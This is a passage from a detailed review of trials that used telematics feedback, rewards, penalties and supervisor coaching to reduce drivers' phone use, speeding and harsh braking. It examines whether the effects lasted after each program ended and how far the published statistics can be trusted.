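These ratios divide percentages rather than seconds, so they are reliable only if the control group's phone use stayed about the same in both periods. Ebert and colleagues write that both successful groups sustained their reductions. In the later figures, from Otto, the group without prizes seems to have lost about a fifth of its effect, though that could be noise.

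These effect sizes are less certain than the table suggests. Ebert and colleagues' federal report, which used an earlier analysis, gave smaller reductions of 14.2% and 24.8% for the two successful groups, or 51 and 90 seconds per hour. For the 2019 trial, it gave larger reductions of 44, 63 and 48 seconds for the three successful groups, compared with the published 38, 56 and 42. The same groups differed significantly from the control group in both analyses, but the gap between 14.2% and 20.5% is wide.

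### Which part of the package lasted

Because each package contained the one before it, the researchers could test what each addition contributed. The federal report gives these P values, before correction for multiple comparisons:

| Addition | During the program | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mount | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Commitment and tips | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Game | 0.007 | 0.43 |
| Prizes | 0.14 | 0.06 |

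The game clearly helped while it was running. After the program, none of the four additions made a significant difference by itself, although the two largest packages still beat education alone. The trial is therefore good evidence that the package had a lasting effect, but it doesn't show which part was responsible.

The P values also allow a rough estimate of how the game's contribution changed. Because the groups were almost equal in size, each effect should be roughly proportional to the test statistic behind its P value. On that basis, the effect in the group with the mount, commitment and tips was about a third of the game group's during the program and about 70% of it afterwards. The game may have added a temporary boost to a smaller, lasting change. But these estimates are noisy, and the difference between the two periods could be due to chance.

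Of the drivers who were sent a mount and answered the final survey, 88.6% said they had one installed, up from 33.2% at the start. Yet the group that received only the mount handled their phones about as much as the control group did. The researchers can't rule out that the mount helped drivers who also had a reason to use it, because they never tested the game without a mount.

Drivers in the successful groups seem to have shifted to hands-free use, as Ebert and colleagues conclude. Their handheld use fell, but the study found no significant difference in total phone use, which includes hands-free use, either during the program or after it. In the 2019 trial, by contrast, total phone use fell by 80 seconds per hour in the group with the lump sum and feedback (16 to 145) and by 68 seconds per hour in the group with the largest weekly payments (6 to 131).

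This difference may help explain why the later change lasted. A driver who moves a call or a map to the dashboard gives up less than one who stops using the phone, and may find the change easier to keep up. But total phone use varies a lot between drivers, so the 2021 trial could have missed a moderate fall in it.

The safety benefit is uncertain in both trials. In 2019, the researchers had no crash claims to check, and none of the programs reduced hard braking or rapid acceleration.

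### The insurance price after the game ended

The longer program's extra weeks should have made little difference by themselves, although they are the most obvious explanation for its lasting effect. In the simple habit model from the previous section, with a 4% daily rate of growth, habit strength reaches 0.87 after 50 days and 0.94 after 70. That 8% gain is far too small to raise the persistence ratio from about 0.2 to between 0.8 and 1. Program length would matter more if phone habits form much more slowly than the model assumes.

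The trials also differed in who was eligible. At least a quarter of the 2019 participants handled their phones for less than 1.2 minutes an hour, so they had almost nothing to cut, and the 2021 trial would have excluded them. This helps explain why the later program had a larger effect in seconds, but not why the effect lasted, since drivers who cut their phone use by more can also relapse further.

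The insurance price is harder to rule out as an explanation. The discount still available after the 2021 program averaged at most about $61, more than the $50 that most paid groups could earn in 2019.

The control group could get the same discount, so the discount alone can't have caused the difference between the groups. It could still have sustained the difference if the program made treated drivers more responsive to it. Many of them had spent ten weeks receiving reminders of the discount and practising the behaviour that earned it, and those in the game had also learned each week how much they used their phones. Control drivers who wanted the discount may not have known how to start earning it.

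The 2019 results count somewhat against this explanation. Like Snapshot customers after the 2021 program, the group that could earn a lump sum but got no feedback had a delayed reward and no weekly messages from the study. Its phone use fell by only 18 seconds per hour, and the interval excludes a reduction of more than 46 seconds. In the federal report, the full package's lasting effect was about 90 seconds. If the price sustained most of that, it must have influenced trained drivers much more than a similar sum influenced untrained ones. That is possible, because the lump sum seemed to have more effect when combined with feedback.

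To settle the question, researchers would have to randomise the pricing as well as the program, so that phone use counted towards the premium for half of the drivers in each group. If the program's effect lasted equally well with and without this pricing, the pricing would not be needed. Comparing the 2019 and 2021 trials is a poor substitute because almost everything else about the program also changed between them.

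The researchers also did not measure what drivers did once the discount was settled, because they stopped at the end of the rating period. *Our research makes roads safer*, a page from Penn's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics (CHIBE), states that the sustained effect "means the drivers formed long-lasting habits". The trial does not establish this, because the mount, a remembered tip or the continuing discount could also explain the result.

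### Seat belts and a shared prize

In a later trial, the same team worked with General Motors and about 1,100 of its customers from 49 US states, instead of an insurer's customers. Ebert, Yan and colleagues published the study in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2025 as *Behavioral Interventions for Increasing Seat Belt Use and Decreasing Distracted Driving*.

The researchers tested two ways of paying people to always wear a seat belt or stay off the phone while driving. BiotechHunter's *Increasing Seat Belt Wearing and Decreasing Handheld Phone Use While Driving*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes a weekly raffle with one winner for each behaviour and a shared pot split equally among everyone with a perfect week. Drivers with a perfect streak midway through the week also got an encouraging message.

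The chance to win a share of a $125 weekly pot made drivers 26% less likely to drive unbuckled during the ten-week program, and they took 33% fewer unbuckled trips after it ended. Dividing the second percentage by the first gives a persistence ratio of about 1.3, but a difference of this size could easily be noise, so it doesn't show that the effect grew.

The money came to $4.40 per driver over the whole program, an average of 44 cents a week, so drivers lost little when it stopped. The streak or the regular reminder may have mattered more than the money.

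This result makes it more plausible that a driving program can have a lasting effect without a large continuing reward. But it is weaker evidence about phone use, because a driver has to buckle up only once per trip but may be tempted to pick up a phone at any moment. Drivers also give up more by ignoring a message than by buckling up, which is almost no trouble.

ConsumerAffairs' *Would you be more likely to buckle up if you got paid?* reports that the shared prize in the seat-belt trial cut handheld phone use by about a minute per hour, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The best group in the 2019 trial had a slightly smaller reduction, 56 seconds per hour, so the seat-belt trial was probably too small to detect a realistic effect on phone use, let alone determine whether it lasted.

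## Randomised trials of scores, warnings and rewards for private drivers

The phone and seat-belt trials focused on one or two behaviours, whereas insurers usually score several at once. The AAA Foundation trial, run by many of the same researchers, was modelled on a typical insurer's program. For twelve weeks, Ebert and colleagues sent 1,077 drivers feedback on speeding, hard braking, rapid acceleration and phone use, and offered them up to $100 for safe driving. The app recorded another 372 drivers, who received no feedback and were offered no reward.

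Drivers in the program did less speeding, hard braking and rapid acceleration than the control group, and most of the difference remained in the six weeks after the feedback stopped. Their phone use did not change.

### Three kinds of feedback with similar effects

The standard-feedback group received scores for all four behaviours, as insurance customers do. Drivers in the assigned-goal group got a weekly target for their lowest-scoring behaviour, and those in the chosen-goal group picked the behaviour and the target themselves. The table shows average rates during the program, adjusted for baseline driving and personal characteristics.

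| | Control | Standard feedback | Assigned goal | Chosen goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding, minutes per hour | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 9.7 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Rapid accelerations per 100 miles | 11.5 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Handheld phone use, minutes per hour | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

Relative to the control group, speeding was 11–13% lower, hard braking 16–21% lower and rapid acceleration 16–25% lower, depending on the kind of feedback.

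About half of the gap in hard braking arose because the control group braked hard more often during the program than before it. Its average rose from 8.8 to 9.7 hard brakes per 100 miles, while the standard-feedback group's fell from 8.5 to 7.8. Without a control group, the measured fall would have been about 8% instead of 20%. These before-and-after comparisons are approximate because the baseline figures are raw averages and the later ones are adjusted.

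The season may explain the control group's decline, since the program ran from spring into summer. Everyone may also have driven carefully at first because being observed by the app was new, and the weekly messages may have kept that effect from wearing off.

Ebert and colleagues expected drivers to improve more if they focused on one behaviour. The overall safety score averaged 79.4 in both goal groups, 78.8 with standard feedback and 76.2 in the control group. The advantage of assigned goals over standard feedback was not quite statistically significant, even before correction for multiple comparisons (P = 0.053). But the three programs differed less in practice than in design, because every treated driver saw all four scores at the start and could look them up each week. In the first week, drivers with standard feedback tried to improve 1.7 behaviours on average, compared with 1.6 for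 those with assigned goals and 1.4 for those with chosen goals.

The maximum reward was $100, but safer driving earned treated participants an average of only $2.67 more than the control group's scores would have earned. They may not have realised how small this difference was, since in the exit survey 67% of them rated the chance to earn money as very or extremely helpful, compared with 54% for the weekly feedback and 49% for the tips.

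### A phone score of 93 out of 100

The researchers were surprised that phone use did not change, because Delgado and colleagues had reduced it with weekly feedback and a similar delayed payment. Ebert and colleagues blame the scores. The average participant handled a phone for 6.3% of driving time but started with a phone score of about 93, compared with 76 for braking and 67 for acceleration. In a Penn Medicine press release, Ebert compares this to giving the average driver's phone use an "A" when it deserved a "C".

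The scoring formula penalised phone use only lightly, so drivers could handle a phone for almost 5% of the time and still score about 90. The payment depended on the simple average of the four scores, which also gave drivers less incentive to give up the phone than to improve their acceleration. An average driver who gave up the phone completely would have raised the overall score by about 2 points, while perfect acceleration would have raised it by about 8.

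Participants seem to have responded accordingly. Only 4% of the assigned-goal group started with phone use as their target, because it was rarely anyone's lowest score. Across the three treated groups, 24% said they had tried to improve their phone use in the first week, compared with 41% for speeding, 45% for braking and 47% for acceleration.

This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it, because every treated driver saw the same lenient score. Phone use may also be harder to change than braking. In the 2019 Snapshot trial, feedback and a lump sum cut phone use by 38 seconds per hour. If only a quarter of drivers in this trial had tried to reduce their phone use, and had cut it by the same amount, the average would have fallen by about 9 seconds per hour, far too little for a trial of this size to detect.

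Ebert and colleagues recommend that insurers put the scores on a common scale before showing them to customers, so that a 90 means the same for every behaviour. A common scale would still only compare a driver with other drivers. Insurers would also have to weight the scores by crash risk to direct attention to the most dangerous behaviour. Ebert and colleagues cite estimates that handheld phone use raises the odds of a crash by 2 to 12 times.

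### What remained after the feedback stopped

Penn Medicine said in a press release that drivers kept their improved habits after the incentives ended. The full results mostly support this, but less clearly for braking and acceleration than for speeding. The table below shows how far each treated group's rate was below the control group's, with P values the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

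| Measure and group | During the program | Afterwards | Persistence ratio | P value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding, standard feedback | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | < 0.01 |
| Speeding, assigned goal | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | < 0.01 |
| Speeding, chosen goal | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | < 0.01 |
| Hard brakes, standard feedback | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.060 |
| Hard brakes, assigned goal | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.9 | < 0.01 |
| Hard brakes, chosen goal | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
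| Rapid accelerations, standard feedback | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| Rapid accelerations, assigned goal | 2.9 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.011 |
| Rapid accelerations, chosen goal | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

All three groups still sped significantly less than the control group. The speeding rates are rounded too coarsely to give a useful ratio, but the speed scores give ratios of 1.0 to 1.1.

Four of the six comparisons for braking and acceleration were no longer significant, although the differences with standard feedback barely changed. The researchers tested each group's change since baseline, so a gap of 1.3 hard brakes could be significant in one group while a gap of 1.7 in another was not.

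The group that chose its own goals is the most likely exception, since it seems to have lost about 40% of its improvement in hard braking and about 20% of its improvement in acceleration. Ebert and colleagues had cited evidence that choosing one's own goals increases intrinsic motivation, so one might have expected this group to keep its improvement best. But the treated groups did not differ significantly from one another, so the apparent fading may be due to chance.

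Averaging the three groups reduces the noise and gives persistence ratios of about 0.8 for hard braking, 1.0 for rapid acceleration and 1.1 for the speed score. In the simple habit model from the theory section, a twelve-week program with a fairly reliable habit (*k* = 0.8) would leave about two-thirds of the effect on average over the next six weeks. The observed ratios are somewhat higher, so knowledge or skill explains them at least as well as habit does.

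Ebert and colleagues conclude that participants cared about safety for reasons beyond the money and had formed habits. The trial can't confirm either claim. It tested only one program length, so it can't distinguish habits from knowledge. Drivers also lost little when the payments stopped, because their improvement had earned them less than $3.

Even so, this study is better evidence than the 2021 Snapshot trial that safer driving can continue without a reward, because no insurance price depended on the recordings and nobody could earn anything by driving safely after week twelve. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram.

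All participants, including the control group, knew that the app was still recording, but treated drivers had also learned what it counted as risky, so they may have been better able to adjust their driving to its scoring. Ebert and colleagues cite one large study of an insurer's customers in which crash claims rose after monitoring ended.

### Penalties that switched on and off

Researchers in Europe and Australia were paying drivers to drive safely before phone apps were common in insurance. *The effect of 'smart' financial incentives on driving behaviour of novice drivers*, by Mortimer, Wijnands and colleagues, reviews these earlier trials. Mazureck and van Hattem (2006) rewarded safe driving with exchangeable tokens and also gave drivers feedback. In a Dutch field experiment, Bolderdijk and colleagues (2011) offered young drivers up to €50 a month for keeping to the speed limit, driving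 less and avoiding weekend nights. Participants drove a smaller share of their distance at 6% or more above the limit. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described the money as a gain or a loss.

Insurers could hardly afford €50 a month, so later researchers looked for cheaper incentives. Mortimer and colleagues put 78 newly licensed Australians in a driving simulator and randomly assigned them to a reward or a penalty, with a maximum of either A$5 or A$15. Those facing a penalty started with the money and lost it for risky driving. The results suggested that penalties may work better than rewards of equal value, that even small amounts reduce risky driving, and that larger amounts may not reduce it further. A simulator run lasts about fifteen minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about months of ordinary driving.

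Mark Stevenson, a road-safety researcher at the University of Melbourne, and colleagues then tested feedback and penalties on the road in *The effect of telematic based feedback and financial incentives on driving behaviour* (2021). They compared a control group with drivers who got weekly feedback by text message and drivers who got the same feedback but also lost money if their risky driving exceeded a threshold.

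Neither program significantly reduced the probability of speeding, hard braking or hard acceleration on a trip. Drivers with both feedback and penalties scored 2.6 points higher than the control group on a composite safety scale from 0 to 100 (P < 0.05). However, this was a secondary outcome, so it is weaker evidence than a significant result on one of the three main measures would be.

The trial by Stevenson, Harris and colleagues, reported in *The effects of feedback and incentive-based insurance on driving behaviours*, had too few drivers to detect effects as small as those the AAA Foundation trial later found. The plan was for 60 drivers per group, enough to detect a fall in the share of trips with speeding from 10% to 5%. In the AAA Foundation trial, which had about 360 drivers per group, speeding fell by about an eighth. An abstract written before the analysis, *The effects of driver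 feedback and financial incentives on driving behaviours* (2019), reports 232 recruits, but only 174 contributed any trips. The results of the two trials are consistent, and the smaller trial is not good evidence that feedback fails.

The Australian trial also had no planned withdrawal period. But in *Persistence or reversal?*, the same team (Mortimer, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when an incentive stops, using data from a randomised field experiment in which the penalties sometimes switched off temporarily. This can happen, for example, when a driver has already lost the most that a scheme can take. The team looked for signs that safer habits carried over into these "off" weeks.

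They found instead that a significant minority of participants drove worse than the control group in the weeks without penalties, enough to cancel the whole benefit of the weeks with penalties. These drivers' persistence ratios were below zero, as the crowding-out account predicts.

The result does not necessarily contradict the lasting effects in the AAA Foundation trial. A driver who expects the penalty to return next week has a reason to speed while it is off, but that reason disappears when a program ends for good. The off weeks may also have been more common among drivers who took more risks. The researchers can adjust for such differences statistically, but this is less reliable than assigning the off weeks at random.

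In the AAA Foundation trial, the final payment depended on the average of the baseline score and all twelve weekly scores, so every week counted equally. A driver who scored badly in the first month could still earn more by improving in the second. Under a scheme with a threshold or a monthly maximum, a driver who has already passed it earns nothing more by improving further.

### A warning light in the car

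Weekly scores arrive long after the behaviour they describe, whereas a light or sound can warn the driver immediately. In a trial by the New South Wales Centre for Road Safety, 106 vehicles had a device that sounded an alert when the driver sped, and the time spent speeding fell in 89% of them. The State Insurance Regulatory Authority's *NSW Young Drivers Telematics Trial* (2019) later tested immediate feedback with 717 active drivers. The treated group had a light that responded to their driving and an app with further feedback. The control group had the recording device but no feedback.

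Over six months, the treated drivers had:

- a 10.9% lower rate of speeding at 10 to 20 km/h over the limit
- a 38.9% lower rate of speeding at more than 20 km/h over the limit
- a 42% lower rate of extreme harsh braking
- a 24.1% lower rate of harsh turning

The improvements in braking and turning lasted throughout the trial, but the improvement in speeding was smaller and varied from month to month. The treated group drove more slowly than the control group in towns and residential areas but faster on freeways and rural roads.

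The device's design may explain the higher speeds. It warned drivers based on the vehicle's true speed, but speedometers commonly read a little high. Drivers who used to keep the needle at the limit could have learned from the light that they could go slightly faster without a warning. If so, the feedback gave drivers accurate information that led some of them to drive less safely, and they could remember it long after losing the device. The regulator suggests basing the warnings on the speedometer's reading instead.

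Higher speeds on rural roads could cancel much of the benefit in towns, because crashes at high speed are more often fatal. About two-thirds of Australia's fatal and serious-injury crashes happen on regional and rural roads, according to *FEEDBACK trial* (Stevenson, Mortimer and colleagues, 2023). The light can also create a risk, since 17% of participants in New South Wales found the immediate feedback distracting.

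The regulator did not follow the drivers after the feedback stopped, and it says the trial offers too little evidence to judge whether the changes would last. The better braking could reflect a new skill or just six months of effective reminders.

### From harsh events to crashes

Insurers and governments care about speeding and hard braking mainly because they want fewer crashes. Ebert and colleagues cite one study in which drivers with high combined rates of hard braking and rapid acceleration were 7% more likely to crash in the following month. But this comparison between drivers doesn't show that reducing one driver's hard braking by a fifth prevents crashes.

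Hard braking often results from another problem, such as following too closely. A driver who responds to feedback by leaving a bigger gap becomes safer, but one who brakes more gently while still following too closely may be in more danger despite getting a better score. Braking hard is also sometimes the right response, and one of the trial's own safety tips urged participants to slam on the brakes if necessary to prevent a crash.

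Speeding is more directly linked to harm, because a faster car takes longer to stop and hits harder. Ebert and colleagues cite official figures that speeding is a factor in 12% of injury crashes and 28% of fatal ones in the United States. If a 12% cut in speeding prevented 12% of those crashes, injury crashes would fall by about 1.4% and fatal crashes by about 3.4%. This is only a rough estimate of the benefit, because the most dangerous speeding may be the hardest to change.

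The New South Wales regulator used a more detailed method, the power model, which relates crashes to average speed:

$$\frac{\text{crashes after}}{\text{crashes before}} = \left(\frac{v_{\text{after}}}{v_{\text{before}}}\right)^{p}$$

Here *v* is the average speed and *p* is an exponent that is larger for more severe crashes. With an exponent of 4, driving 2% slower would prevent about 8% of crashes. From the speeds in its trial, the regulator estimated that giving every young driver in the state such a device would prevent 159 casualty crashes a year, 2 of them fatal and 59 causing serious injuries. This assumes that the state's roughly 490,000 drivers aged 17 to 24 would respond like the volunteers and that the effect would not fade. The regulator itself considers the volunteers more safety-conscious than most.

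In Penn Medicine's press release, Ebert gives a much larger figure, saying there could be 300,000 fewer crashes a year if everyone in the United States joined a program like those in the AAA Foundation trial. That is about 5% of the 6 million or more crashes that happen each year. The trial provides no direct evidence of a fall in crashes. In the exit survey, 5.2% of the control group and 5.2% of the treated drivers reported a crash in the past 18 weeks.

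This does not refute the forecast, because the first six of those 18 weeks came before the program. Chance alone could also have produced a difference of nearly 3 percentage points in either direction, many times larger than the difference a 5% relative fall would make.

A much larger British trial measured crashes over a full year. *Driver2020* (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024) offered a telematics app to randomly selected people aged 17 to 24 who had just passed their driving test. The app scored their driving out of 10 each week. Speed made up half of the score, time of day a fifth, and braking, cornering and journey length the rest. Drivers with a good week could earn a small reward such as a coffee voucher, and those who avoided repeated bad weeks stayed in a monthly draw for free car insurance.

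The app had no detectable effect on crashes. The 2,234 drivers in the telematics group who completed every survey reported 0.041 collisions per 1,000 miles, against 0.039 for the 2,258 in the control group. But few drivers used the app. In the summary report, Helman and Weekley (2024) say that between 3% and 16% of the people offered the project's five programs for new and learner drivers used them. If 16% of a group used an app that cut their crashes by a fifth, the group's crash rate would fall by only about 3%.

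*Driver2020* is therefore good evidence that simply offering new drivers an app achieves little, but it is weak evidence about the effect of using one, because there were too few users for the researchers to compare their crashes separately. Users described their own driving as more "inattentive, careless, irresponsible and risky" than similar drivers in the control group described theirs. The app may have made them drive worse or made them more aware of how they already drove, and the survey can't show which.

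The Australian FEEDBACK trial, also led by Stevenson, should provide better evidence. Stevenson and colleagues planned to recruit 3,610 drivers aged 18 to 20 in their first year of provisional licensing and to count crashes using police reports, which do not depend on participants' honesty or memory. After four weeks of recording, half the drivers would receive feedback for 20 weeks and start with A$120 in a "safe driving account". They would lose A$24 for each month in which they missed a personal target. The targets would depend on each driver's recent scores and could become stricter but never easier, so that even careful drivers would have something to work on.

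The trial would also test whether changes in driving last, by recording everyone for another four weeks after the feedback and penalties stopped. With over 1,500 drivers in each group, it could measure a lasting change in speeding or braking about twice as precisely as the AAA Foundation trial did.

Even this trial would detect only a very large effect on crashes. The researchers expected 3% of the control group to have a police-reported crash over 24 weeks and hoped to halve that to 1.5%. The number of drivers needed in each group is approximately

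$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the control and treated groups that crash, and 7.84 corresponds to the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect at P < 0.05. The required number rises steeply as the expected effect shrinks:

| Fall in crashes | Share of treated group that crashes | Drivers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | About 1,500 |
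| 20% | 2.4% | About 11,400 |
| 5% | 2.85% | About 198,000 |

A halving is an ambitious target because the team's previous road trial found only a 2.6-point improvement on a composite score. If the true effect is closer to the 5% implied by Ebert's forecast, the FEEDBACK trial will almost certainly fail to detect it, and only an insurer has enough customers to run a trial large enough to do so.

The FEEDBACK trial does not seem to have produced results yet. In April 2024, when the researchers last updated its entry in the Australian and New Zealand clinical trials registry (ANZCTR, *FEEDBACK trial*, 2023), it was listed as "not yet recruiting", with the first participant due to join that May.

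## Experiments with truck, van and bus fleets

Employers can have a supervisor go through a driving record with the driver, which insurers rarely do. In a controlled study by NIOSH, the US occupational safety institute, drivers improved more when supervisors coached them than when they got only a warning light. The improvement was still there about three months after the coaching stopped, a withdrawal period roughly twice as long as those in the insurance-style trials. But the researchers followed vehicles rather than individual drivers, and the drivers still worked for the people who had coached them.

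Evidence from other fleets is weaker, mostly because the researchers had no comparable drivers who went without feedback.

### Warning lights and coaching at 20 sites

Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, studied 315 vehicles at two US companies from April 2012 to July 2014. One company delivered refrigerated goods to convenience stores by truck, and the other sent technicians in pickups to oil and gas sites. Each vehicle had one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. The monitoring system saved 30 seconds of video whenever the vehicle braked, turned or swerved hard enough to exceed a threshold.

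The companies' 20 sites formed three groups. After a baseline period, drivers in the first group got a warning light, and later the light plus coaching. The second group got the same two programs in the opposite order, and the control group got neither. In the final period, the lights and coaching stopped but the recording continued. At the trucking company, each program lasted six months, according to *Evaluation of feedback to truck drivers to increase safe driving*, a set of preliminary slides by Bell, Wirth and colleagues.

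The light was green during smooth driving and flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. Supervisors received no reports about it. In the coaching period, supervisors were supposed to meet every driver who had a serious event that week, show the video in private and discuss how to avoid a repeat. They logged at least one session with 258 of the 292 drivers who had a serious event, though at one site they reached only about half.

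An algorithm selected what to record, and the system randomly picked one video per vehicle per day to measure the results. The vendor's trained reviewers checked each video for about 60 behaviours, such as texting or rolling through a stop sign, and rated it from 0 to 4. The main outcome was the share of videos rated 3 or 4.

The threshold for these videos stayed fixed throughout the study. The vendor normally adjusts it as drivers learn to "drive softer", so that supervisors always have videos to review. This may be sensible for coaching, but it makes a fleet's raw event counts hard to compare over time.

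| Share of videos | Baseline | During the program | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risky driving, treated sites | 10.5% | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Serious risky driving, control sites | 12.6% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| Driving unbelted, treated sites | 21.3% | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| Driving unbelted, control sites | 31.2% | 40.1% | 25.3% |

For the treated sites, "during the program" means the period with both coaching and lights. At the sites that had not yet had coaching, 7.5% of videos showed serious risky driving with lights alone.

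Bell and colleagues report odds ratios. The odds are the number of serious videos divided by the number of other videos, and the ratio compares how far the odds changed in each group:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\text{treated odds during} \,/\, \text{treated odds at baseline}}{\text{control odds during} \,/\, \text{control odds at baseline}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the treated sites improved more. Coaching with lights had a ratio of 0.52 against the control group (95% interval 0.33 to 0.82) and 0.61 against lights alone (0.43 to 0.86). Lights alone had no clear effect, with a ratio of 0.86 against the control group (0.51 to 1.43).

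These ratios may overstate the effects. The paper also gives the number of videos in each category, and applying the formula to those counts produces ratios closer to 1:

| Comparison | Published ratio | Ratio from the counts | Ratio from the counts, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching and lights against control | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Coaching and lights against lights alone | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
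| Lights alone against control | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Treated sites against control, afterwards | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

The published ratios are almost exactly the squares of the others. This could happen if the analysis added two groups or periods where it should have averaged them. We can't confirm this from the counts, because the researchers' model also allowed for repeated videos from the same vehicle, and the seat-belt ratios fit the pattern less well. Such an error would not change the P values, but it would mean that coaching with lights cut the odds of serious risky driving by about 28% relative to the control group, rather than 48%.

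The control group is also weak. The researchers assigned the 13 oil and gas sites at random but not the seven trucking sites, and the control sites began with more risky driving. Their model used the vehicle as the unit of analysis, although everyone at a site may share a supervisor and local habits. With only five control sites, one new manager could shift the group's average, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

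The study is weak evidence that warning lights fail to reduce harsh braking, because the light responded only to how the vehicle moved, while the reviewers also scored texting, seat belts and eating. A driver who braked more gently because of the light would trigger fewer recordings, but the remaining videos could show just as much texting. In the New South Wales trial, which measured braking directly, young drivers with a light and an app braked harshly much less often.

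### Three months without coaching

The follow-up lasted about three months, according to NIOSH. During that time, serious risky driving fell further at the treated sites and rose slightly at the control sites. Relative to baseline, the treated sites improved by 1.7 percentage points more than the control sites during the coaching and by 3.8 points more afterwards, which gives a persistence ratio of about 2.

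No theory of lasting change predicts that an effect will double when the program ends. Chance may explain part of the increase, because the control group's final figure is based on only 137 serious videos. The figure for the coaching period also includes the first weeks, when supervisors had not yet met many of the drivers. By the final period, all the treated sites had completed both programs.

Staff turnover could explain some of it too. Bell and colleagues counted 625 drivers in the 315 vehicles, and when a driver left, a new employee could take over the vehicle and enter the study. If the riskiest drivers quit or lost their jobs after a few coaching sessions, the site's average would improve and stay improved without any driver forming a new habit. If untrained replacements diluted the effect, the drivers who stayed must have improved more than the average did. The researchers could not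 reliably link videos to individual drivers, so they could not determine which of these happened.

Some feedback also continued. Every site, including the control sites, still displayed a weekly chart of the miles its drivers had covered without a serious event. Supervisors lost online access to the videos but could still request one from the vendor, so drivers had some reason to think their boss could learn of serious mistakes.

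The seat-belt results show how much a persistence ratio depends on the control group. Bell and colleagues write that the treated sites did not maintain their greater improvement in belt use (odds ratio 0.57, interval 0.16 to 2.00). Yet drivers at those sites hardly relapsed, going unbelted in 14.2% of videos during the coaching and 14.9% afterwards. The persistence ratio falls to about zero because the unbelted rate at the control sites dropped from 40.1% to 25.3%. Nobody knows why it dropped so much, so it is hard to say whether the treated drivers kept a benefit from coaching or would have buckled up by then anyway.

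The study could also have tested a longer gap after coaching. The second group finished its coaching one program earlier than the first, so by the final period its drivers had gone much longer without it. If coaching wears off, they should have relapsed further than the first group. Bell and colleagues combined the two groups for this period, so their published results don't show whether they did.

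A later study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute also followed drivers after coaching stopped. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022), a trade magazine's report of a conference talk, describes one month of baseline recording, nine months of monitoring and coaching, and two months of withdrawal. The researchers tracked 354 drivers in seven fleets. The magazine gives results for two of them:

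| | Fall in serious events during coaching | Fall after coaching stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 64% | 73% |
| Fleet H | 37% | 69% |

If both columns are relative to baseline, the ratios are about 1.1 and 1.9, though without a control group they aren't true persistence ratios. The magazine's wording could also mean that the rate fell by another 73% in one fleet and 69% in the other after the coaching stopped. Either way, the drivers in these two fleets did not return to their old behaviour within two months. Two fleets out of seven may not be typical, and one month is a short baseline for rare events, so the agreement with the NIOSH study is encouraging but not strong evidence.

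### A blocked camera and a fall of 52%

Vendors often cite an earlier Virginia Tech evaluation of DriveCam, a camera and coaching service. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski carried it out for the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the US regulator of trucks and buses. They reported in *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010) that safety-related events per mile fell by 38.1% at Carrier A, a long-haul carrier, and by 52.2% at Carrier B, a local one.

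Each carrier had recorders in 50 trucks. For four weeks the recorders gave no feedback, and for the next 13 weeks drivers had a warning light and managers could coach them from the videos. The study had no control group and no period in which feedback was withdrawn. The published P values, 0.046 and 0.03, appear to come from one-sided tests, judging by the test statistics beside them. Neither result would be significant with the usual two-sided test.

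Carrier B had the larger fall but much worse coaching. Of the drivers who returned a questionnaire after a coaching session, only 1 of 14 at Carrier B had watched the video, compared with 8 of 10 at Carrier A. Managers at Carrier B mostly sent everyone messages through the dispatching system, such as a reminder to obey the company's seat-belt policy.

Its drivers also blocked the camera that faced them. This happened in 2 events during the baseline and 276 during the program, and reviewers can't see an unfastened belt through a blocked camera. Dividing the reported events by the miles driven shows how much this matters:

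| Events per 10,000 miles | Carrier A, baseline | Carrier A, program | Carrier B, baseline | Carrier B, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver unbelted | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| No belt violation recorded | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The entire decline in events at Carrier B came from those with an unbelted driver. Other events became more frequent, although their baseline rate is based on only 16 events. Some drivers probably started to buckle up after the reminders, but others may only have hidden that they were still unbelted. At Carrier A, where drivers rarely blocked the camera, both kinds of event became less frequent.

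Hickman and Hanowski also compared drivers at Carrier A who had reviewed a video with their manager to those who had not. Events fell by 42.4% among the 13 coached drivers and by 34.1% among the other 23. Only the coached drivers' reduction was statistically significant, and FMCSA's report credits the videos. But the two reductions are similar, so most of the improvement may have come from the light, from knowing that managers could now see the videos, or from something unrelated to the program.

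The most impressive figure, a 75.5% fall in the rate of severe events, comes from the same 13 drivers. An executive at Lytx, the vendor of DriveCam, quoted it to Heavy Duty Trucking as a finding of the research. The fall was not statistically significant, and all 36 drivers studied at Carrier A had only 16 severe events in total over 17 weeks.

A figure of 52.2% also appears in a calculator that Virginia Tech built to help fleets weigh the cost of safety technology. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020) reports that the calculator uses an estimate that video monitoring prevents 20% to 52.2% of large-truck crashes caused by driver error. If the upper figure comes from Carrier B, it describes recorded events rather than crashes. Carrier B had three collisions in the whole study, too few to show any effect on crashes.

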